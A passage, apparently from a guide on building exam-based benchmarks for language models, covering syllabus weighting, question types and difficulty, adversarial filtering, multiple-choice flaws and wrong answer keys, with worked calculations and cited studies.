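Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to illustrate the drawback of choosing benchmark questions for convenience. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues describe working with larger numbers as a weakness of language models, so a model's score on AIME problems wouldn't predict its performance on the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

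Old AIME papers all have easy numbers, so a random sample of their problems would not test a model on awkward ones. A physics bank full of 2 kg masses and 30-degree slopes has the same limitation. The benchmark's builder can add versions with awkward numbers and score them separately, or limit claims about the results to problems with easy arithmetic.

### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose an evaluator ignores the blueprint and runs a model on everything in the physics bank, which holds 400 items.

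| Section | Syllabus weight | Items in bank | Share of bank | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 30% | 200 | 50% | 95% |
| Electricity and magnetism | 25% | 100 | 25% | 90% |
| Waves | 20% | 50 | 12.5% | 70% |
| Heat | 15% | 40 | 10% | 60% |
| Modern physics | 10% | 10 | 2.5% | 40% |

There are at least three ways to turn these results into one number:

Bank average = (190 + 90 + 35 + 24 + 4) / 400 = 85.75%

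Syllabus-weighted score = 0.30 × 95 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 78%

Equal-weight score = (95 + 90 + 70 + 60 + 40) / 5 = 71%

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The bank average is the share of the bank's questions that the model gets right, which a student who practises from the bank would want to know before using the model to check answers. The syllabus-weighted score measures how well the model does on the course if each section counts in proportion to the time spent teaching it. The equal-weight score measures how well the model does on the average section, and would interest someone who cares as much about modern physics as about mechanics.

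78% is the number to report for a claim about the course. The average across the question bank is almost eight points higher because half of its questions are on mechanics, the model's best section.

In general, if section *s* has weight *w*, *n* items and score *p*, the weighted score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

and each item in a section counts for *w*/*n* of the total. A mechanics item counts for 0.30/200, or 0.15 percentage points, and a modern physics item counts for 0.10/10, or a full point.

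The evaluator can get the same result by stratified sampling. Ignoring cognitive level, they would draw 30 mechanics items, 25 on electricity and so on down to 10 on modern physics. These counts match the syllabus weights, so the plain average of the marks estimates the 78%. A simple random draw of 100 items from the bank would estimate the 85.75% instead. It would contain two or three modern physics items on average, and about one draw in twenty would contain none.

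Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how someone divided up the syllabus. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes a similar problem in combining benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. Suppose the physics department split modern physics into relativity and quantum physics, with five items each, and the model scored 40% on both. The equal-weight score would fall from 71% to 65.8%, even though no answers had changed. The syllabus-weighted score would stay at 78%, because the two new sections would share the old one's hours.

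Published benchmarks have the same kind of imbalance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and counted 1,534 questions in professional law but only 91 in college physics. Law makes up nearly 12% of the questions, while an equal share would be under 2%. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a set of university course questions, 113 of the 305 text questions are in physics and 98 in mathematics, so the average mainly reflects performance in those two subjects.

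The weight given to each subject can change which model ranks first. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested models on entrance exams for selective Greek schools, with 151 open-ended questions in mathematics, 61 in Greek and 9 in physics. With every question counting equally, Qwen3-32B beat Gemma-4-26B by 84.2% to 83.5%. Averaging the three subject scores puts Gemma ahead, by 79.3% to 77.7%.

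That reversal depends on half a mark in physics, where the percentages imply that Gemma earned 6.75 of the 9 marks and Qwen earned 6.25. If they had tied in physics, Qwen would have led under both methods. Kyriazi and colleagues warn against relying on the physics scores, and it is sensible to treat the two models as level.

### Thin sections and items that span sections

Syllabus weighting corrects for an unbalanced bank, but it makes the total depend more on the sections with the fewest items. One more right answer in modern physics would raise that section's score by ten points and the syllabus-weighted score by one point, but the bank average by only a quarter of a point. Relying heavily on a few items increases the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score.

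Benchmarks often have very few questions on some topics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has 200 undergraduate problems, with only three each in graph theory and operations research. Gabay and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 100% on three multiple-choice questions about union-find, a data structure for keeping track of groups, and 87% when told to work step by step. They asked each question five times, so the 87% is 13 right answers out of 15. Repeating a question gives a steadier result for that question, but three questions are still very few for judging a topic.

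Later cuts can also leave a section with too few questions, even when the builder planned it properly. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about Kiswahili, using a grid of nine areas of language and seven school levels. The team cut 307 questions to 150, mainly by dropping those that every trial model got right and favouring those that separated strong models from weak ones. They meant to keep a balanced spread, but the cuts removed every pre-primary question and 80% of the questions on pragmatics and discourse.

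The ranking of the ten trial models did not change, so a check on rankings alone would have missed the loss. Expert review then reduced the set to 135 items, about two per cell, and Lelièvre and colleagues sensibly do not interpret scores for single cells. A builder who filters items by difficulty should first set a minimum number of items for each section.

The obvious fix for a section with too few questions is to write more. If that isn't possible, the builder can merge it with a related section, preferably before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to hide a bad result by merging.

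Xie and colleagues propose a statistical method for making scores more stable in subjects with few items. In their data on 4,272 models, those that score high in one MMLU subject tend to score high in the others, with a median correlation of 0.92 out of a possible 1. The method estimates a model's ability in all the subjects jointly and pulls the estimates towards a shared overall ability. It relies on results from many models, and about 98% of the models they used were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models. It could also hide part of a weakness that a section score is meant to reveal, such as a model being bad at modern physics but good at the rest of physics.

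Questions that draw on several sections of the syllabus can also distort the overall score. Gabay and colleagues' 377 questions have 598 topic labels, or about 1.6 each. Counting a question under each of its labels is fine when topic scores are read separately, but averaging those scores counts some questions two or three times. The overall score should therefore count each question only once.

One option is to assign each question to a single category. Lelièvre and colleagues choose the category by what someone must know to answer the question, whatever it appears to be about. They put a question asking for the Kiswahili term for a verb's negated form under explicit grammatical analysis, although its subject is verbs. By the same rule, a physics question about a charged ball on a string belongs to mechanics if the exam paper gives the electric force and answering the question requires balancing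 the forces.

The rule fails when a question draws equally on two sections. If the exam marks the question's parts separately, each part can be an item with its own section. Otherwise, the builder can count half the item in each section or give such questions their own row in the blueprint. A separate row is better when combining ideas is part of what the course teaches, because the other two options would hide a model's failure to combine them.

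### Publishing the section scores

Readers need section scores, not just the bank average, to apply their own weights. A university that doesn't teach modern physics can drop that section and divide the remaining 74 weighted points by 0.9, which gives the model 82%. A university that spends equal time on all five sections would give it 71%.

Section scores also show where a model is unreliable. In Schroeder and colleagues' middle-school test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84% overall on a majority vote of three runs, but its section scores ranged from 70% to 99%. The best model scored at least 97% in every section. Section scores are therefore most informative for models in the middle and lower part of the range, which include the small models a school might want to run on its own computers.

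Publishing section scores takes little effort and is already common. About 80% of the entries in Bean and colleagues' review reported scores for some subset of the items, although the subsets could be levels of difficulty as well as topics. A useful table gives each section's weight, number of items and number of right answers, and the rule for items that span sections. Results for each item are even more useful, because readers can regroup the items to match their own syllabus. For sections with few items, the raw count should appear next to the percentage, because readers are less likely to read much into "4 of 10" than "40%".

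## Choosing the mix of question types and difficulty

A blueprint that lists only topics and cognitive levels doesn't specify the type or difficulty of the questions. The 20 questions on waves in the physics blueprint could be multiple-choice items or long derivations, and a model may do well on one type and badly on the other. The builder also has to decide how hard the questions should be, and for whom, because the questions students find hard are often not the ones models get wrong.

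### What each type demands

The table lists the common types. A rubric is a list of the points or steps that earn marks.

| Type | What the solver has to do | Usual marking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer choice | Recognise or work out one right option | Compare the letter with the key |
| Multiple-answer choice | Judge every option separately | All or nothing, or partial credit |
| Numerical | Reach a value with no options to compare it with | Accept values within a stated tolerance |
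| Short answer | Produce a term, phrase or formula | Accept anything equivalent to the key |
| Derivation or proof | Give a valid chain of steps | Marks for each step, by rubric |
| Code | Write a program that works | Run it on test cases |
| Diagram-based | Read a figure, or draw one | By answer type; drawings by rubric |
| Essay | Select material and build an argument | Rubric or examiner's judgement |
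| Project | Plan, build, test and write up a larger piece of work | Rubric for the product and the report |

The marking rule can change a score a good deal. Take a multiple-answer item on which A and C are right and a model picks A, C and D. All-or-nothing marking gives it 0. A common partial-credit rule, the F1 score, gives it

F1 = 2 × right picks / (options picked + right options) = (2 × 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

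A model that picked all four options would still get 4/6, or 0.67.

Differences in scoring may explain why studies disagree about whether multiple-answer questions are harder. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) used 32 single-answer, 32 multiple-answer and 32 true/false questions. Models averaged about 94% on the single-answer questions and did worse on the other two types. In *EduArt*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) tested 12 models on 871 art-history questions and found multiple-answer questions easier than single-answer ones, after adjusting for language, images and model. They scored the multiple-answer questions by F1, which gives partial credit, and think this is the likely reason.

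Partial credit can also hide how rarely a model gets a whole task right. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams, includes forms with up to about 40 blanks and scores each form by the share of blanks filled in correctly. A model that fills in 90% of blanks correctly scores 90%, but if its errors were independent, it would complete a 40-blank form without a mistake only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). The share of forms completed without a mistake is therefore better evidence that a model can file forms, though the share of correct blanks suits a claim about its knowledge.

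Numerical questions give a model no options to guess from. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same 670 questions in two formats, one where the model picked from four options and one where it wrote a program and was graded on the number the program returned. With defective questions removed and scores corrected for guessing, models still scored 12 to 27 points lower in the program format. Some of that gap may come from having to write working code, so it probably overstates how much the options help.

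A benchmark that includes derivations needs a rule for marking correct answers reached through wrong working. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave marks for each stage of a solution and accepted any valid method, but gave zero when a model forced faulty steps to produce the correct value. The best models of late 2025 still scored almost full marks on the text problems, so strict marking doesn't by itself make a test hard. Marking rules for essays can be too lenient. *JFinBench* scores an essay by the share of the answer key's main points that it covers, so a long answer could score well without a good argument.

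The choice of question types can also change which model ranks first. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on *EduArt*'s single-answer questions, at 96.5%, although the top five models were too close to separate. With all seven question formats weighted equally, it scored 68.9%, 14 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.3% on single-answer questions to 6.2% on finding the incorrect words in a text. A drop that large suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format as well as with art history. The formats also differ in content, since all the questions that were not multiple choice were in Italian and about Renaissance painting.

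The effect of question type can be mistaken for an effect of subject matter. On the Iranian doctoral exams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points lower in electrical engineering than in computer engineering. 61% of the electrical questions had a figure, compared with 23% of the computer ones. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found that all four models scored at least 80% in both subjects on text-only questions, and that the electrical deficit disappeared once they adjusted for figures.

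### Bloom's taxonomy and teachers' ratings

Educators often sort questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking in six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The two cognitive levels in the physics blueprint are a coarser version of this ranking. In a statistics course, stating the definition of a median is remembering, calculating one for new data is applying, and designing a survey is creating. Borges and colleagues had two specialists label 207 EPFL questions, and the specialists placed most of them in the first four levels.

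The taxonomy describes what a question asks for, not how hard it is. Recalling an obscure date is at the lowest level, but most people can't do it. For models, studies differ on which levels are hardest. At EPFL, GPT-4 did worse on the higher levels and on questions that instructors rated harder. *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (2023) instead found models weakest in the middle of the taxonomy, which includes calculation questions, and better at analysing and evaluating. Both results are from 2023–24 models and may not hold for current ones.

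Instructors' ratings are predictions about students, and the best test of how well such predictions carry over to models comes from the Korean university entrance exam. For *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected 339 mathematics questions with official error rates, each based on hundreds of thousands of examinees. When models could reason at length, the points that examiners had assigned to a question explained 5% of the variation in how often models got it right, but the points took only two values, 3 and 4, so they could never have explained much. Students' actual error rates, a near-perfect measure of difficulty for students, still explained only 18% of the variation.

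Other exams show a similar mismatch. In *RIDE* (2025), human difficulty ratings of competition problems had a correlation of only −0.52 with models' accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect match. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) used the official difficulty levels of the Graduate Record Examination. People's accuracy fell as the level rose, but models' accuracy did not clearly fall.

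Asking a model to rate the questions doesn't solve this. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model wrote 378 questions and labelled each one's difficulty and Bloom level. The two labels almost duplicated each other (rank correlation of 0.90), and the questions it labelled harder tended to be longer. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed with each other more than with students' results.

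Bloom levels and instructors' ratings are still worth recording because they show whether a test's demands on a model match the course's demands on its students. To find out which questions are hard for models, the builder has to run models on them and count how often they answer correctly.

### The Illinois control-systems course

A course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign shows how much a conclusion can depend on the mix of question types. AE 353 teaches third-year aerospace students to design control systems. In autumn 2024, Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the coursework to the free version of ChatGPT. The homework had automatically graded questions, the exams had both automatically graded and written questions, and each of the three projects required Python code and a report.

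The published totals come from the most favourable set-up, in which ChatGPT received the relevant lecture notes and made repeated attempts. On homework, the researchers used the grading platform's right-or-wrong feedback to refine those attempts.

| Part of the course | Implied weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
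| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

The weights follow from the other numbers because they must add up to 100% and reproduce both totals, which gives three equations for three unknowns. A later syllabus, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *AE 353* (2026), has the same split, with the 50% for exams divided into 30% for midterms and 20% for the final.

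Over the whole course ChatGPT finished 2.75 points behind the class. Now suppose a benchmark builder leaves out the projects because a script can't mark them, and rescales the other weights to add up to 100%:

ChatGPT = (0.20 × 90.38 + 0.50 × 89.72) / 0.70 ≈ 89.9%

Class = (0.20 × 91.44 + 0.50 × 84.81) / 0.70 ≈ 86.7%

ChatGPT now leads the average student by 3.2 points. In the other version it falls just short, even though every answer and every mark is the same.

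The tipping point is easy to find. If projects carry a share *w* of the marks and the rest stays split 2 to 5 between homework and exams, ChatGPT's lead is

3.2 × (1 − *w*) − 16.65 × *w*

which reaches zero when *w* is about 0.16. A course that gives projects 10% of the marks would put ChatGPT ahead, and one that gives them 20% would put the class ahead. Counting every piece of work equally would shift the balance even further from the real course, since 92 of the roughly 115 pieces were homework questions. Homework would then make up 80% of the score instead of 20%.

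The low project score doesn't necessarily show a failure of reasoning, since ChatGPT scored 86.5% on the written part of the final, which also called for worked solutions. *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* (Larson, 2025), the university's own news article, contrasts an A on straightforward homework with a D on "higher-level problems that require reasoning". But the projects differed from the exams in several other ways. They needed code whose parts worked together, where ChatGPT scored 58.5%, and a long report, where it scored 65.8%. The researchers also had it produce each project one section at a time. The scores alone can't show which of these differences mattered most.

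These results are for a free chatbot from 2024 and don't show how a current model would score on the projects. But the point about reweighting applies to any model that is better at some types of question than others. Melkior Ornik, who taught the course, told Larson of plans to include more higher-level questions and perhaps more project work. This would probably have lowered ChatGPT's total even if the model had stayed the same.

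### Spreading difficulty so that a test separates models

A question helps to rank two models only if one is more likely than the other to get it right. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, describes this with a simple formula. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty *b* on the same scale, then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The table applies the formula to two models with abilities 0 and 1.

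| Question | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (*b* = −3) | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| In between (*b* = 0.5) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Very hard (*b* = 4) | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

The questions that best separate two models have a difficulty between the two models' ability levels. A test made only of very hard questions ranks them as poorly as one made only of very easy ones. Real exams contain many questions outside the useful range. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran four models in two languages, and all eight runs got the same 209 of the 433 questions right and the same 28 wrong, so only the other 196 affect the models' ranking.

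The builder seldom knows which models people will want to compare later, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, recommend spreading questions evenly across difficulty levels by default. If a test has more questions in one range of difficulty than elsewhere, two models may differ mostly in the ranges with fewer questions, and their scores will understate the difference. Only an even spread rules out this worst case when nobody knows where the models differ. Sun, Yu and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only within a range where the test has no questions, repeating the test may never reveal the improvement.

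Sun and colleagues checked how evenly 25 popular benchmarks spread their questions by difficulty. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. The scale is based on the results of a particular group of models, 12 for most of the benchmarks, so a different group could change these figures.

An even spread of difficulty is a sensible default for ranking models, but a test meant to represent a course should match the course's spread. If most of the exam is easy for current models, a high score is the correct result, even though the best models will get similar scores. A builder who wants to both represent the course and rank the best models can keep a core set that matches the course and add a harder set with a separate score.

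### Keeping only what current models fail

A quicker way to get a hard test is to run current models on a large pool of questions and keep the ones they do badly on, as Humanity's Last Exam did. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) also used this method. It began with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored so high on them that there was little room to tell the models apart. Its makers kept the ten groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest.

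The filtered set no longer represents the course. Even the mildest filter, which drops only the questions that every model answers correctly, changes the scores a lot. If the Iranian exams lost their 209 such questions, GPT-5's score would fall from 79.9% to 61.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 71.2% to 44.4%. GPT-5's lead would nearly double, from 8.7 points to 16.7, although it would still come from the same 75 answers. A reader would conclude that the models know much less engineering, and differ much more, than the full exams show.

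*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering out questions a model answers correctly can remove whole skills from a test, because the task may require skills the model already has. If current models can all do integration, a filtered calculus test may contain no integration questions, and a later model that can't integrate would lose no points for it.

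If a filter keeps only the questions a model fails, those with wrong answer keys are especially likely to pass, because the model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose a bank of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys, and the model is right on 90% of the 970 sound questions. It fails 97 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 with wrong keys, so wrong keys make up 3% of the bank but about 24% of the test. *ARCH-B* (2026) ran four models on 2,200 candidate questions and kept the 1,013 that no more than two models answered correctly. All four missed 147 of these. Questions that every model misses may be hard, ambiguous or invalid, and the benchmark's makers reviewed all 1,013 by hand.

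The bias against the filter models held down early scores on Humanity's Last Exam. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a filtered test can also be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained base as the filter model. It found that strong filters left all the scores in a narrow range, so a few answers could change the models' ranking.

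The size of this bias depends on the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started from 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and dropped only those that all seven models in a fixed pool got right, which left 1,696. They then repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time. The ranking held, and mid-ranked models scored within three points of the average of the models still in the pool.

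Their figures also show how much being in the pool lowered each model's score. Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.9% on the 1,505 questions selected without it. The published set has 191 more that only Llama, of the models in the pool, got wrong, so its score there is 796 out of 1,696, or 46.9%, six points lower. Mistral Large, the strongest model in the pool, lost less than one point. Comparing a new model with Llama on this test would therefore make the new model look better than it should.

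Filtering doesn't keep a test hard for long, either. The seven pool models scored between 47% and 75% on the published questions. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above 75%, and the best had reached 91.6%.

### Fixing the mix before running any model

Setting the weights before seeing results prevents a benchmark's builder from choosing them with the results in mind. A builder who set them afterward could weight AE 353's projects above or below 16% and find a reason for either choice.

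1. State the claim, such as "how the model would do on the marked work of this course".
2. Give each question type the share of marks it has in the course. If the test has to leave a type out, narrow the claim to match.
3. Combine types with topics in the blueprint. If all the electronics questions have figures, write some without, or say that the test can't tell weakness in electronics from weakness in reading figures.
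4. Write the marking rule for each type, including tolerances and partial credit.
5. Record difficulty from students' results if the course has them, and from teachers' ratings otherwise. Match the course's spread, easy questions included.
6. If the test also has to rank strong models, add a separate harder set. Pick its questions by expert judgement or with models that will not appear in the results, and have someone solve every question that all of those models fail.
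7. Publish the plan with a date, then run the models.

The results should break the total down by question type as well as by section, again with weights and counts. They should also give the total without any type that is hard to mark, since readers will compare the result with tests that left that type out. Counts matter most for large assignments. AE 353 had only three projects, each worth about 10% of the marks, so 20 more points on one project would have raised ChatGPT's course total by two points and closed most of the gap with the class.

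Builders who use models to filter questions should name those models in the results and mark their scores, as Huang and colleagues do for the model in their pool that had also written the questions. It also helps to report how many questions no model answered correctly and how many every model did, since the second number shows how close the test is to saturation.

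## Checking multiple-choice questions for flaws

Faults in individual questions can make a test's score misleading even when the test matches its blueprint exactly. Some multiple-choice questions let a model find the right option without the reasoning they are meant to require, which raises the score. Others have confusing wording, a second right option or a wrong answer key, which mostly lowers the score. These effects can cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the questions are sound.

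### Finding the right option without the reasoning

A blind guess on the four-option coin question has a one-in-four chance of being right. If the writer had used 1.5 as a distractor instead of 2/3, a model could rule it out without solving the problem, because no probability exceeds 1, and a guess among the other three options would be right a third of the time.

An answer that stands out from the distractors takes even less knowledge to find. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models the options from multiple-choice items without the questions. One question had asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine on the grounds that the other three belong in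 a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which tests the same chemistry without giving the answer away, and the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

Options can also reveal the question. One item in *BenchMarker* lists used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that sees only this list can guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable. It could also get the same mark without knowing anything about recycling, by choosing the can because it is the only drink on the list.

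### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model either knows the answer to an item or picks blindly among its *k* options. Blind picks produce *k* − 1 wrong answers for every lucky right one, so *W* wrong answers imply about *W*/(*k* − 1) lucky ones. If the model got *R* items right, the number it knew is roughly

*R* − *W* / (*k* − 1)

Under the correction for guessing, a model that gets 70 right and 30 wrong on 100 four-option items would have known 70 − 30/3 = 60 of them. With ten options per item, the same results would give 70 − 30/9, or about 67. The correction is therefore useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. It can't change the ranking of models on a single test if all the items have the same number of options and every model answers all of them.

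The assumption of blind guessing is often wrong. If the model could rule out two of the four options on every item it didn't know, half its guesses would be right. The 30 wrong answers would then imply 30 lucky guesses, and the model would have known only 40 items. The formula can also deduct too much, because a good distractor attracts models that share a misconception, and their wrong answers aren't guesses. It is sensible to report both the raw and corrected scores.

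Another approach is to discourage guessing in the first place. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, describe scoring rules from education that do this, such as deducting marks for wrong answers while letting the model abstain. On a four-option item, a deduction of a third of a mark makes a blind guess worth nothing on average:

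1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

Such a rule also rewards a model for identifying problems it can't solve. That ability is useful, but it differs from solving problems, and the score mixes the two.

### An audit of 12 benchmarks

The *BenchMarker* toolkit uses language models as judges to look for three kinds of flaw. It searches the web for each item, tests whether models can answer from the options alone, and checks the wording against 19 rules from an education rubric. The rules require, for example, one clear problem in the question, a single best answer, plausible distractors and numerical options in ascending order. Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules.

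The toolkit's makers compared the judges with 8,042 human judgements. About half of these were existing labels on exam questions written for students. The table gives the results for the strongest judge on each check. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Check | Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 0.44 |
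| Options give the answer away | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing rules, benchmark items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 |
| Writing rules, student exam items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 |

The last row is the most relevant to exam-based benchmarks. Flaws were rare in the student exams, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 93% of the time. Gemini agreed only 86% of the time, which means that more of its flags were wrong than right. *BenchMarker* uses whichever model does best on each rule, which should help, but its flags on exam questions are only suggestions for a person to check.

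The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, four of which come from student exams.

| Benchmark | Found online | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams, many subjects) | 45% | 64% |
| ARC (school science exams) | 39% | 43% |
| SAT (school mathematics exam) | 24% | 25% |
| AQuA (graduate-level mathematics exams) | 17% | 44% |
| TruthfulQA (written by its makers) | 47% | 97% |
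| Seven others, mostly by crowd workers or models | 0–6% | 77–100% |

Exam questions had fewer writing errors, but they were also found online more often than any others except TruthfulQA's, many of them as study aids on flashcard and tutoring sites. The most common error in exam questions was the lack of a clear focus, which affected about a quarter of them, while 11% had implausible distractors. The 64% figure for MMLU includes flaws such as unsorted numbers, which rarely stop a capable model, so not all of those questions are unusable.

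Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest. Contamination is a likely reason for the gap, but popular study questions may also be easier or come from easier subjects, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. On the SAT and AQuA items, the models did slightly worse on the questions found online, although those samples had only 104 and 127 items.

Models scored lower on questions with writing errors. On MMLU, they averaged 77% on questions with two or more errors and 83% on the others. Removing questions with two or more errors from all 12 benchmarks moved models by up to two places in the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Some of that movement is chance, since removing the same number of questions at random also swapped second and third place. Gemini led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points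 on the cleaned set. Badly written questions therefore affect rankings mainly where models' scores are already close, as they often are at the top.

### The dispute over answering from the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat a model's ability to answer correctly without seeing the question as evidence that multiple-choice tests are open to shortcuts. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on items not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. After correcting for guessing, the model could identify the right option for about 19% of MMLU items and 34% of MMLU-Pro items.

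These figures measure how much information the options contain about the answer, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses, because Qwen3-4B had been trained on the same kind of item. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model that can see the question doesn't necessarily rely on cues in the options.

They object more broadly that choosing an answer is easier than producing one, and most people who use chatbots want them to produce answers. They propose answer matching, in which the tested model answers the question without being given options, and a second model compares its answer with the reference answer. Comparing two answers is a narrower task than judging one without a reference, and recent models are good at it.

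Chandak and colleagues tried answer matching on hard mathematics problems whose free answers a program could check. Its marks agreed with the program's almost perfectly, at 0.97 on a scale like kappa, while multiple-choice marks reached only 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice mismatches were problems the model got right with options and wrong without them. The comparison used free answers as the standard, so it shows that the formats test different things, but not that multiple choice is a bad measure of how a model would do on a multiple-choice exam.

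*BenchMarker* argues that an item can be sound even if models can answer it from the options alone. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. A model that works out the question and answers it has used much of the knowledge the item was meant to test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this rule cuts the share of items with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. On MMLU, it leaves 9% of items with a shortcut.

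Chandak and colleagues also report 83% for TruthfulQA, but this is a different measurement. It is the trained Qwen model's score on a revised version with two options per item, where guessing earns 50%.

Models' written reasoning gives the *BenchMarker* view some support. Balepur and colleagues looked at MMLU items where models had tried to reconstruct the missing question from the options. The reconstruction matched the real question 77% of the time when the model chose the right option and 13% of the time when it chose a wrong one. But a model that had seen an item in training could also have remembered its question. Balepur and colleagues can't rule this out, although none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word. The problem is worse for TruthfulQA, since nearly half of its items are online. The true share of suspect items there is probably between 6% and 83%.

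The two groups also report different effects on rankings. In the *BenchMarker* audit, removing the items with shortcuts left the order of the ten models unchanged. Chandak and colleagues found that the order clearly changed when they removed the answer options. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while several commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, moved up. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%. Both results can be right, because dropping a few items is a much smaller change than asking models to write answers instead of choosing them.

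Converting a multiple-choice test to answer matching can upset the balance of subjects set by its blueprint, because some questions have to be dropped. Many don't make sense without their options ("Which of these best describes…"), and others have several acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions for such reasons, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could get credit by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once.

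The question format should depend on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the claim is about passing a course's own multiple-choice exam, the benchmark should keep the answer options, since students can exploit them too. If the claim is about reasoning, the builder should remove the options from every question that works without them, drop the questions that don't, and write new ones for any parts of the test plan left empty.

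### Wrong answer keys

Removing the options doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. The most thorough check of MMLU's answer key is MMLU-Redux, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing the questions to their original sources where they could. They found errors in more than 9% of the questions they checked. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

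The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had an error, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one question, the answer marked as the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. Many faults probably arose when the questions were copied from their sources. In some chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A, which pushed out the last option, and an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

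Wrong answer keys can make a model look much less knowledgeable than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the error-free ones. Gema and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but this overstates the change, because the earlier rank was among all the models on a public leaderboard and the later one was among ten. Llama also shared first place with three other models, and each of the four answered just one more of the 43 error-free questions correctly than the models in fifth place.

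Humanity's Last Exam was likely to have a worse problem with wrong answer keys, because they easily pass the filter Phan and colleagues used. Wrong keys harm short-answer questions as much as multiple-choice ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. These were text questions chosen because they need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the exam.

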